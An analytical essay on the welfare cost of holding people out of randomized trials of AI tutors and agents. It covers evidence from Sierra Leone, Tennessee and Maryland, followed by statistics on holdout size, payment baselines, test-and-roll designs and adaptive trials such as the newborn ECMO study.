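Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly picked 24 of 48 math classrooms to use Guided Learning, a study mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in two of their four weekly lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they learned. The other 24 classrooms kept four ordinary lessons a week. After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher (95% CI 0.027 to 0.488) on a test that an outside firm wrote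 and administered.

Google and Fab AI equate this gain over two months to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent is so large partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year. The conversion implies that a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.21 SD.

The holdout had 892 of the 1,763 students. If one unit of welfare is one student doing one SD better, the holdout lost about 230 units, with a confidence interval of 24 to 435. This assumes that students who missed one of the two tests would have gained as much as those who sat both. The loss was very uneven, because the benefit was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD of starting math skill. A holdout student who started one SD above average lost about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below average lost about 0.06.

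Holdout students may have gained a little from the trial anyway, because the researchers trained all the teachers before drawing lots, and many teachers taught both a Gemini class and an ordinary one. But the description of the design mentions no later access to Gemini for the holdout classrooms, although providing it the following term would have been an obvious way to make up for the lost access. The lottery is easier to defend here than for most software, because even the Gemini classrooms sometimes had too few devices.

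### Khanmigo in remedial sessions

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers. It comes with practice exercises from Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. In each of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the tutor and exercises in daily remedial math sessions for two school years. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which at 14 of the schools already included other practice software at least some of the time.

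The program raised math scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.084 SD for the second, when students practiced more, although the difference between the years could be due to chance. About 800 control students went without the program in the second year, losing roughly 67 units of welfare in total.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder prefers the larger figure of 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Both figures come from the same comparison, but 0.084 SD averages over everyone assigned, including the many students who left the remedial program during the year because their scores improved. Multiplying 0.14 by all 800 control students would give 112 units and overstate their loss by about two thirds, and a payer who made the same mistake would overpay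 by as much.

Most of the gain may have had nothing to do with AI. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor, which estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used their time best. Students with the program practiced for 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone would predict a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, a range that includes the measured 0.084. The holdout group probably lost a better set of exercises, and a contract that paid an AI agent for the whole 0.084 SD would mostly be paying it for those exercises.

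Measuring the tutor's effect separately from that of the exercises requires a holdout group that gets the exercises without the tutor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment in the same county with more than 6,000 students. The experiment randomized both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. It lasted one class, so students without the tutor gave up little. The AI improved students' accuracy on the next question, but its estimated effect on a test a week later was small and imprecise.

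Some control students in the main trial got Khanmigo later, more or less by accident, because Oreopoulos and Low had assigned grades rather than individual students. A child could move up into a grade that used it, or out of one. About a quarter of the second-year control students had used it the year before. The license cost about $15 per student per year, so scarcity was hardly a reason to leave anyone out.

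### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland had piloted a chatbot that answered questions using a course's own materials, and was considering giving it to every instructor. Axel Persaud, who oversaw the pilot, said in *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that "anecdotal reports have been pretty good", but the university decided to run a trial first.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025. Among sections of the same course, students with access finished with grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian article about the paper, gives this difference as 4.12 points out of 100, in a comparison of 1,353 students. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, or 2.88 points, which was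 not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD.

Only about 15% of students with access used the chatbot. If it had harmed only those students, each of them would have had to lose about 28 points for the average to fall by 4.12. That is hard to believe, so either access affected students who never opened the tool or something else lowered the grades. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) quotes the provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggesting that an official chatbot may have signaled that AI was acceptable in general, which prompted students to use other AI tools. Students in classes with the chatbot may also have gone to office hours less. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences between those who got the chatbot and those who didn't could account for part of the gap, particularly if some graded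 more strictly than others. Harm is the most likely explanation, and the drop in course activity supports it, but I would put less weight on the exact figure of 0.37.

Students in the holdout group lacked access only to the university's own chatbot and could still use ChatGPT or Gemini. If they made up half of the 1,353 students in the same-course comparison, going without the university's chatbot kept them from losing about 2,800 grade points in total.

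| Trial | Effect of access per student | Students in the holdout | Withheld welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | +0.26 SD | 892 | +230 |
| Tennessee, second year | +0.08 SD | about 800 | +67 |
| Maryland, same-course sections | −0.37 SD | about 680, if half | −250 |

The totals give a sense of scale but should not be added together, because one SD on a math test in Port Loko is not worth the same as one SD of college grades.

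### Being left out of something harmful

If Maryland had trusted its pilot and given everyone the chatbot, it would have had little reason to suspect harm. Most students would never have opened the tool, and an instructor whose class averaged a few points lower than usual would probably have blamed the class or the exam. The holdout spared its own members the loss and allowed the university to detect it, which gave the university a reason to protect everyone else.

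The holdout protected students only in comparison with a full rollout. If Maryland had shelved the chatbot, no student would have lost anything, whereas the trial revealed the harm because the students given access suffered it. Random assignment left the students without access better off, the reverse of the usual worry about holdouts.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) averages 14 other experiments and finds a gain of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. However, in *AI tools might help teachers. Students?*, Meltzer describes a Stanford review of 52 studies that concluded most AI tools don't help students learn. Both can be true if a minority of tools help a lot. Based on the pooled average, students in a new holdout group should expect to learn somewhat less than those given the tutor, though there is a real chance they would be better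 off without it.

A rough calculation shows why testing can still be worthwhile. If a new tutor is equally likely to turn out like the one in Sierra Leone, Tennessee or Maryland, its expected effect is about −0.01 SD. On average, then, the holdout group gives up nothing, and a school that adopts the tutor untested gains nothing. A school that tests first and drops the tutor if it does harm can expect a gain of about 0.11 SD for each later student. These odds are based on only three trials, and a real trial can give the wrong sign. But testing can be worthwhile even if the odds aren't exactly even, provided that harm is reasonably likely and the school acts on what it learns.

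Whether access appears to help or harm can also depend on what researchers measure. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial in a course on mathematical proof, where 75 students got AI support early and 78 had to wait. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm that everyone took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment, though chance could explain that gap. An agent paid for homework scores would have earned money for a benefit that did not show up on the exam, and students who had to wait may have lost nothing that mattered to them.

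Harm can also occur even when the average effect is near zero. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in Turkey that gave an AI assistant to teachers instead of students. Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students whose teachers were weaker before the trial. Those students were better off in the holdout group, even though the total welfare withheld from that group was about zero.

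### After a tutor has worked

None of this justifies withholding a tutor that has already helped in the same setting. If Google repeated the Port Loko trial next year in the same schools, with the same kind of lessons, the bad results from Maryland would not justify a new holdout, because they are weak evidence against a benefit measured directly in Port Loko. The Maryland students were undergraduates with an optional chatbot that hardly any of them opened. In Port Loko, teachers planned lessons around Gemini, and 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms used it for at least 12 hours.

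A skeptic could say that this single trial is weak evidence, because the tutor's maker helped run it and its interval nearly reaches zero. I think those are fair reasons for another trial, but not necessarily for another group with no tutor in those schools. Google and Fab AI are already running trials in several countries, and results from places where the benefit is still unknown would help answer the skeptic. The best estimate for Port Loko is that each student left out for a term loses a quarter of an SD. New trials there could compare two ways of teaching with Gemini, so every student gets some version of what worked.

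At Maryland, the evidence now suggests that giving students the chatbot needs more justification than withholding it. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university is still holding off on a wider rollout, so most students outside the trial have not received the chatbot, though forty courses currently have it. Instructors in those courses know about the findings and have received guidance on using AI in teaching, but it would be good to know whether the guidance works before relying on it. A randomized comparison among those courses could test this, and this time the students without the chatbot would be getting the safer option.

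### Whether a new model reopens the question

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November 2025, with about three weeks of the Port Loko trial left. All the Gemini classrooms switched together, so the estimate of 0.258 combines the effects of both models, which can't be separated. Google and Fab AI deliberately allowed the change because ordinary classrooms get updates too. If each update restored real uncertainty about whether the tutor helped, the trial's results would have been out of date before it ended.

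One way to keep up is to randomize students between versions. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to different AI models, human tutors or no tutoring, without telling those in the AI group which model they had. Once a no-tutor comparison exists, later rounds could drop it and estimate a new model's benefit in two steps:

*effect of new model = effect of old model + (new model's result − old model's result)*

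However, each added comparison increases the uncertainty. If a second trial as precise as the one in Port Loko found no difference between the old Gemini and a new one, the new model's estimated benefit would still be 0.258, but the interval would widen to about −0.07 to 0.58. Because that interval includes zero, after just one update the trials would no longer be statistical proof that the tutor helps.

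A wider interval around the same estimate still leaves reason to believe it, so it doesn't by itself restore clinical equipoise, but a change in how the tutor works might. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a model's version number can be a poor guide to whether equipoise has returned.

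A different way of teaching with Maryland's chatbot would be a better reason for a new trial than a much stronger model. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, but about 85% of students never used the chatbot, so its quality can't have been the problem for them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from tools that instructors fitted to their own courses, including practice tutors that withhold final answers and a pre-class quiz that makes students explain their reasoning.

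An AI tutor that helped one group of students may not help another. In Port Loko, the estimated benefit of Gemini shrinks to zero for students who start about 1.3 SD below average in math. Experts could honestly disagree about whether it would help in a school where most students are that far behind, so a holdout there would be much easier to defend than in the schools where Google and Fab AI found the gain. A tutor may also add less in places where qualified teachers are not as scarce as in Sierra Leone.

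Schools can watch for some of these changes without withholding access from anyone. In Port Loko, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2% contained direct solutions. If an update raised the share with direct solutions to 30%, schools would have good reason to doubt the old result and test again, even if the new model scored higher on every math benchmark.

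## How large a holdout should be

The number of people a holdout needs depends on what its results are for. A few dozen may be enough to learn whether an AI agent helps at all, if the benefit is large. A payer who wants to measure the benefit and pay for exactly that much may need thousands, and the larger the benefit, the more those people lose in total by going without the agent. When a company tests an agent to decide whether everyone else should get it, the right size also depends on how many people are waiting for the decision.

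### From holdout size to precision

Suppose N people are available and a share p of them, picked at random, goes into the holdout. Outcomes differ from person to person with standard deviation σ, and the AI doesn't change that spread. The average outcome of n people has variance σ²/n, so the holdout's average has variance σ²/(Np) and the principals' average has variance σ²/(N(1 − p)). The estimated treatment effect is the difference between the two averages. Its variance is the sum of theirs, which simplifies to σ²/(Np(1 − p)), and the standard error is the square root:

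*standard error = σ / √(Np(1 − p))*

The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times this standard error. Researchers usually count an effect as detected when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if there were no effect. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. In the Camden trial, 800 patients were split evenly and about 62% returned to the hospital, so σ is 0.49 and the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 9.6 percentage points, which matches the figure the researchers reported.

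With 100,000 people, the formula gives:

| Share held out | People held out | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.0063σ | 0.018σ |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.0145σ | 0.041σ |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.0318σ | 0.089σ |

In a population of 100,000, cutting the holdout from 50% to 5% spares 45,000 people and makes the minimum detectable effect only 2.3 times as large. Cutting it further to 1% spares just 4,000 more and again more than doubles the minimum detectable effect. Once the holdout is small, nearly all the noise comes from it, so precision depends on the number of people in it and hardly at all on their share of the population. A 5% holdout at a firm with 2,000 customers has 100 members and would probably miss any effect smaller than 0.29σ.

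The formula also assumes that people are randomized individually. In Port Loko, whole classrooms were randomized, and students who share a teacher tend to have similar results. With 1,763 students randomized individually, the standard error would have been about 0.05 SD. The published interval implies about 0.12 SD, roughly what 290 individually randomized students would have given. Adding students to each class would have reduced the standard error only slightly, so a much more precise estimate would have required more classes.

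### Detecting an effect and measuring it

When the holdout is a small part of the population, the standard error is close to σ/√n, where n is the number of people held out. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to τ gives the number needed to detect the effect:

*n = 7.84σ²/τ²*

The total welfare withheld is n times τ, or 7.84σ²/τ, so it falls as the treatment becomes more effective. If τ is 0.1σ, detection takes a holdout of 784 people, who together lose 78σ, equivalent to 78 people each losing one standard deviation of welfare. If τ is 0.5σ, it takes 31 people, who together lose only 16σ because the holdout is 25 times smaller, though each person loses five times as much.

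The pattern reverses when a payer wants to estimate the baseline to a fixed precision. A standard error of 0.02σ requires a holdout of 2,500 people whatever τ is, because the precision of the holdout's average doesn't depend on the other group's outcomes.

| True effect | People needed to detect it | Withheld welfare | People needed for a standard error of 0.02σ | Withheld welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
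| 0.1σ | 784 | 78σ | 2,500 | 250σ |
| 0.5σ | 31 | 16σ | 2,500 | 1,250σ |

With a standard error of 0.02σ, the estimate will be off by more than 0.02σ about a third of the time. Keeping the error below 0.02σ in 95% of cases would take about 9,600 people.

A payer can avoid much of this loss by setting the required standard error as a percentage of the benefit. When τ is 0.1σ, a standard error of 0.02σ is 20% of the effect. When τ is 0.5σ, it is 4%, which is probably more precise than the payer needs. Accepting 20% in both cases would reduce the holdout for the more effective agent from 2,500 people to 100 and the loss from 1,250σ to 50σ. The payer's typical error in dollars would be five times as large for this agent as for the less effective one, but the payment would also be five times as large.

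Researchers can't choose exactly the right size in advance, because it depends on τ, which the holdout is meant to estimate. If they recruit 784 people in case the effect is only 0.1σ, but it turns out to be 0.5σ, those people lose 392σ in total, when a holdout of 31 would have been enough. One way to limit that loss is to change the odds of assignment as results come in.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

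Suppose the payer has 100,000 people and σ is 10 points on the welfare scale. The agent raises welfare by one point and earns $10 per point for each principal. With 2,500 people in the holdout, the agent serves 97,500 principals, and the correct payment is $975,000 a round. The standard error of the estimated gain is about 0.2 points, which changes the payment by about $197,000. Serving more principals doesn't average this error away, because all their payments depend on the same baseline.

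Noise averages out over repeated rounds if each round has a new holdout. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 25 rounds that total would be just under $1 million, or about 4% of the $24 million owed. A bias grows faster, in proportion to the number of rounds. If the baseline is always 0.1 points too low, perhaps because the agent performed badly in the month used to set it, the payer overpays by $97,500 every round. After four rounds the total overpayment is about as large as the typical noise, and after 25 it has reached $2.4 million. So over a long contract, a small random holdout is a better basis for payment than a precise but biased comparison.

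Noise still matters if the same people stay in the holdout. If they happen to be a little healthier than the principals, they will probably be healthier next year too, so the error repeats as a bias would. Replacing them each round avoids this and spreads the loss of assistance across more people. But replacements who used the agent last year may have kept some of its benefit, and some may now rely on it.

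A contract can also turn noise into bias. The company that runs the agent may refuse to pay money back after a round in which its principals seem to do worse than the holdout. It would then be paid for errors in its favor without paying for errors against it. In this example, an agent that did nothing would earn the company about $79,000 a round on average. A holdout of 10,000 would roughly halve that. Carrying losses forward against later earnings would also roughly halve it, without withholding the agent from more people.

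A smaller payment holdout also increases what the agent's company stands to gain from each point a holdout member loses. That gain is $390 here and would be $990 if the holdout had only 1,000 people.

### Testing on some, then deciding for the rest

Often the purpose of a trial is a decision. A company tries an agent on some of its customers and then gives everyone else whichever option did better, a design called test-and-roll. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, measure how well such a design does by its regret, the welfare lost compared with giving everyone the better option from the start. If m of the N people take part in the test, half with the AI and half without, then

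*regret = (m/2) × |τ| + (N − m) × |τ| × e*

where e is the chance that the test picks the worse option. The part with m/2 is the cost of testing, because half of the participants get the worse option, whichever it turns out to be. If the AI helps, this is the withheld welfare of the holdout. If it harms, the people who lose are those who received it. The rest of the formula is the risk of a wrong decision for everyone else. A larger test raises the cost of testing but lowers e, which is

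*e = Φ(−|τ|√m / (2σ))*

when outcomes are equally spread in both groups. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

Dividing the regret by |τ| gives the expected number of people who get the worse option. For 5,000 people and an effect of 0.14σ, the formula gives these numbers:

| People tested | Get the worse option in the test | Expected to get it afterwards | Total |
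|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1,175 | 1,225 |
| 656 | 328 | 152 | 480 |
| 1,666 | 833 | 7 | 840 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | under 1 | about 1,250 |

Testing half the population almost guarantees the right decision, but it leaves about as many people with the worse option as testing only 100 people, which leads to the wrong decision nearly a quarter of the time.

Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that any test larger than N/3 has more regret than a test of exactly N/3, however large the effect and however noisy the outcomes. The hardest case shows where the third comes from. When the effect is tiny compared with the noise, the test is little better than a coin toss, and e is about ½ − c√m for some small number c. Substituting this into the formula gives an expected total of

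*N/2 − c(N − m)√m*

people with the worse option. The test therefore does the most good when (N − m)√m is as large as possible, which happens at m = N/3. Beyond that point, each extra participant adds little information and leaves one person fewer to benefit from it. Larger effects are easier to see, so they need smaller tests.

The limit of a third of the population covers both halves of the test, so the holdout should never exceed a sixth. Any smaller size can be the best choice, depending on the effect and the noise. The proof assumes two options, an even split, normally distributed estimates, and a company that adopts the winner however narrow its lead. There is no such limit with three or more options if the spread of outcomes differs even slightly between them.

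N should include only people whose treatment depends on the decision. If a new model will replace the agent in six months, N excludes customers who arrive after that, so the test should be smaller.

Some companies might prefer to give the agent only to the kinds of people it helps. The Port Loko results, for example, would suggest giving it to students who start out stronger in math. Estimates of who benefits usually improve more slowly with sample size than estimates of the average effect, and Kawato and Sakaguchi find that this lowers the limit. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m^0.4 instead of 1/m^0.5, the limit is 29% of the population.

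### Choosing a size below the limit

One cautious approach is to pick the size whose worst possible regret is smallest, called the minimax choice. Without further assumptions this gives no answer. If the effect could be arbitrarily large, the worst case is infinite for every size, and if the noise could be arbitrarily large, every test is a coin toss in the worst case. Kawato and Sakaguchi therefore assume a largest possible effect and calculate the minimax number of people to test, with standard deviations of 2 in the treated group and 4 in the holdout:

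| Largest effect assumed | N = 200 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 180 | 534 |
| 3 | 30 | 56 | 86 | 244 |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 106 |

As the population grows from 200 to 5,000, the test grows about tenfold at most, so a smaller share of people is tested. The size of the test also depends heavily on the assumed maximum. For 500 people, raising the maximum from 1 to 10 cuts the test from 100 people to 24, so anyone approving such a test should ask how the maximum was chosen.

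Evidence from similar trials is a firmer basis for estimating the effect. Suppose a school system with 20,000 students thinks a tutor's effect lies between 0.07 and 0.28 SD, roughly the effects of Khanmigo in Tennessee and Gemini in Port Loko. Kawato and Sakaguchi's results then rule out any test with fewer than 402 students or more than 2,622. Half of the students in the test, between 201 and 1,311, would go without the tutor, assuming the system could assign students individually.

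Their simulation of a job-training program shows what oversized tests cost. It draws on the Job Training Partnership Act experiment, a US trial with 9,872 people in which the offer of training raised earnings over 30 months by $356 after costs. Individual earnings varied by more than $16,000, so the effect is very hard to see. Kawato and Sakaguchi simulated 10,000 tests for each population size. Here regret is a percentage of what the whole population would gain from getting the better option:

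| Share tested | Regret, N = 1,000 | Wrong choice, N = 1,000 | Regret, N = 20,000 | Wrong choice, N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 42.9% | 42.4% | 28.2% | 18.7% |
| Half | 45.9% | 41.3% | 31.9% | 14.5% |
| Two thirds | 47.9% | 39.7% | 36.1% | 10.6% |

With 20,000 people, testing two thirds instead of one third nearly halves the chance of a wrong choice but costs participants and everyone else about $560,000 more in total. With 1,000 people, even the best test size lowers regret only to about 43%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A small organization with noisy outcomes would do better to rely on trials run elsewhere.

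Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, get a single best size by adding a prior, a statement of what the company believes before the test. They assume that each option's average outcome comes from the same normal distribution with standard deviation ω. If k = σ/ω, the best number of people for each half of the test is

*n = √(Nk²/4 + (3k²/4)²) − 3k²/4*

They estimated the prior for website designs from 2,101 earlier tests. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the formula gives 2,284 people per group, while a conventional power calculation for a 2% improvement gives 18,468. The smaller test leads the site to choose the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, but it yields 476 more clicks overall because the wrong choices mostly occur when the two pages are nearly equal. As the noise grows relative to ω, the group size given by the formula approaches N/6, or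 N/3 for both groups together, which is the same limit that Kawato and Sakaguchi reach without a prior.

A company that already expects one option to win should split the test unevenly. Feit and Berman's example is a retailer that mails catalogs to 100,000 customers and expects about a quarter of its mailings to lose money. The best test mails 1,884 people and holds out only 588. This is a reasonable argument for small holdouts, but it depends on an unbiased prior. A company selling an agent will usually be confident in it, and good early reports, like those on Maryland's chatbot, are not enough to justify that confidence.

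Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, calculate how many patients a trial needs so that choosing the treatment with more successes loses at most a small amount on average, whatever the true success rates. Their calculation uses neither a prior nor a population size. If the acceptable loss is one percentage point in the success rate, 145 patients per group are enough. A trial with 80% power to detect a one-point difference would need 30,912 per group.

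The gap is so wide because picking the worse of two nearly equal treatments does little harm, and a trial is unlikely to pick the worse one when the difference is large. The expected loss is greatest between these extremes. With 145 patients per group, the standard error is at most 5.9 points, and the expected loss peaks when the true difference is about 4.4 points. The trial then picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time, so the expected loss is about one point (23% of 4.4).

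Manski and Tetenov assume a very large population and leave out the trial's own cost, so they recommend the same sample size for a town and a country. A trial of that size would also be no use for setting payments, because its 95% interval would extend more than 11 points either side of the estimate, too wide to tell whether a payer owed a large sum or nothing.

*Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a trial that will lead to a separate decision for each group of people. If outcomes vary equally in every group, the best design enrolls each group in proportion to its population share raised to the power two thirds. With two groups, one that has 10% of the population would make up about 19% of the trial, so its members would be roughly twice as likely as others to end up in the holdout. In return, the decision about their group would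 be more reliable. Whether this is fair depends on whether the people held out are among those who later benefit.

### When testing never ends

All the test-and-roll results assume that the test ends, so the holdout loses something once and then everyone outside the test gets the winner. A holdout kept permanently as a baseline for payment loses the benefit every round. If 2,500 people go without an agent whose effect is 0.1σ per round, they lose a total of 250σ in the first round and 2,500σ over ten. After the first few rounds, the results may affect only how much the payer pays the company that runs the agent, not who gets it. The N/3 limit therefore can't justify a permanent holdout, even one of 1%.

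Repeated holdouts are easier to justify when each one improves what later people receive. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that aspirin can help prevent. Populations change, so doctors need an updated score every few years. But women with high scores take aspirin and then often stay well, so a new score fitted to their records would underestimate their risk. To avoid this, a random group goes without the score and gets ordinary care, and statisticians fit the next version to that group alone.

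The best holdout size, n, minimizes the sum of two losses. The loss within the holdout is proportional to n, while the loss from an inaccurate score, which falls on the rest of the population of N, is roughly proportional to N/n. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to √N, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate a best size of 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same number of expected cases. They advise choosing the larger size when in doubt, because a holdout that is too small can do more harm than one that is too large by the same amount. Feit and Berman found the same for website tests.

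Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can itself be unethical, because everyone then gets a worse score. They accept that the argument fails where it is intolerable for even one patient to go without. The argument also depends on the holdout improving later care. A holdout used as a payment baseline could meet that condition if each round also tested whether the agent's latest version still helped and the payer withdrew versions that didn't. If the agent hasn't changed and nobody would act on the result, the holdout's only remaining purpose is to make the bill more accurate.

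### Holdbacks on large platforms

Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* describes the usual arrangement at technology companies, which launch a feature for nearly everyone and keep 1% to 5% of users on the old version to see whether the benefit lasts. A feature that seemed to raise some measure by 3% in a two-week test might raise it by only 1% after three months, once the novelty has worn off. Spotify acknowledges that these users are missing something a test has already found to be better, and it advises teams to give the holdback an owner and an end date. Without an owner, a holdback can run indefinitely while nobody looks at the results.

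*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, where tests typically lasted between three days and three months. The participants thought effects rarely changed direction later. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. That is reassuring for a company deciding whether to launch something, but payment depends on the size of the effect, which changes more often. Pinterest tested notification badges that at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A contract that fixed the rate on early results would have paid nearly three times what the later effect justified.

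Occasionally an effect reverses over time. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer of the checks that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An agent paid on one-month results would have earned money for making the product worse.

The best-known long holdout is also at Facebook, where since 2013 a random 0.5% of users have seen no ads in their main feed. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's software assigns users permanently when they join, so new users keep entering both groups. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer was real. From the answers they estimated that the typical user would want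 $31.95 to give it up in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The minimum detectable effect was $3.18 a month, so the ads are unlikely to do users much harm or good, at least as users value it.

The comparison measures what one person gains by not seeing ads while everyone else still does, so it doesn't show what would happen if Facebook had no ads at all. The group without ads also answered the survey at a higher rate (3.1%) than the group with ads (2.4%), which could have biased the result slightly.

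The 0.5% holdout has about 15 million members, since Facebook has more than 3 billion users according to Collis's slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Detecting an effect as small as 0.01σ would take about 78,000 members. Only about 13,000 answered the survey, so it was less precise than the holdout's size would allow. A loss of $3 a month per person would be hard to detect in that survey, but across 15 million people it would total $45 million a month. If being left out harms people at all, a company with billions of users should set the holdout as a number of people instead of a percentage.

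According to Collis's slides, people in the holdout also don't know they are in it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that no ethics board reviewed their study. Few people would object to not seeing ads, and the survey suggests that people in the holdout neither gained nor lost much. Secrecy would be much harder to defend with an agent that reminds people to take their medicine, because people who knew they didn't have the agent could look for help elsewhere.

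### Getting the same precision from fewer people

Researchers can shrink a holdout without losing precision by using what they know about people before the assignment. Suppose the holdout happens to start out 0.05σ healthier than the principals, and that health beforehand has a correlation of 0.7 with health afterwards. About 0.035σ of any later gap then comes from the unequal start, and the researchers can subtract it. This is called covariate adjustment. If r is the correlation between the earlier information and the outcome, the adjustment leaves only a share 1 − r² of the variance, and the number of people needed falls in proportion:

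*people needed after adjustment = (1 − r²) × people needed before*

With a correlation of 0.7, the holdout shrinks from 2,500 people to 1,275, and with 0.9 it shrinks to 475. If the agent's effect is 0.5σ, a holdout of 475 reduces the withheld welfare from 1,250σ to about 240σ. The adjustment is especially useful when the same people stay in the holdout for many rounds, because it removes much of the lasting difference between the groups that would otherwise bias the results. The contract still has to fix the method in advance, as the Kenyan trial showed.

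The earlier information can include the agent's own forecasts. These are unsafe as a baseline, but they are safe for adjustment if the agent makes one for every person before the random draw. If it lowers every forecast by five points, the average forecast falls by five points in both groups and the difference between them stays the same. It can't skew the forecasts in its own favor because it doesn't yet know who will be in the holdout. The payer can therefore use what the agent knows about people without having to trust it.

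Adjustment helps least with rare events, which are hard to predict for any one person. The larger trial that the Kenyan researchers considered would have left about 69,500 patients without AI Consult. If patients' records had a correlation of only 0.2 with treatment failure, adjusting for them would have reduced that number by fewer than 3,000.

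## The newborn ECMO trials and adaptive assignment

Researchers who fix the size of a holdout in advance may keep withholding a treatment long after early results favor it. Response-adaptive assignment avoids this by changing the odds during the trial, so that more people get whichever option is doing better. The best-known attempt tested ECMO in newborns whom doctors expected to die. It assigned only one baby to conventional care, and many doctors were not convinced by the result. Two later trials assigned another 102 babies to conventional care.

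### A treatment for babies expected to die

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) does the work of the lungs outside the body. A pump draws blood from near the heart and passes it across a membrane, where it takes up oxygen. The machine then warms the blood and returns it. Ventilators can damage a newborn's lungs, and ECMO lets doctors turn the ventilator down. But ECMO requires surgery and blood-thinning drugs, and doctors worried about bleeding in the brain.

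By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan had tried ECMO on 55 newborns who were close to death. Of the 40 who weighed more than two kilograms, 28 survived. The team believed that at least 80% of such babies would die on conventional care with a ventilator and drugs. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues wrote that they felt compelled to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to "withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients".

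Other doctors had reasons to doubt ECMO. A trial in adults in the 1970s had found no improvement in survival, and the impressive results in newborns came from hospitals that had no comparison group treated at the same time. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) also cites a hospital where all 15 babies with the same lung condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

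### The Michigan urn

Bartlett's team used randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. For each baby, a statistician draws a ball, notes the treatment and puts the ball back. The statistician then adds a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

The first draw was ECMO, and the baby survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby had a one in three chance of conventional care, received it, and died. That death added another ECMO ball, making the odds 3 to 1 in favor of ECMO. The third through tenth babies all received ECMO and survived. Each survivor added an ECMO ball, so the chance of conventional care fell from one in four for the third baby to one in eleven for the tenth.

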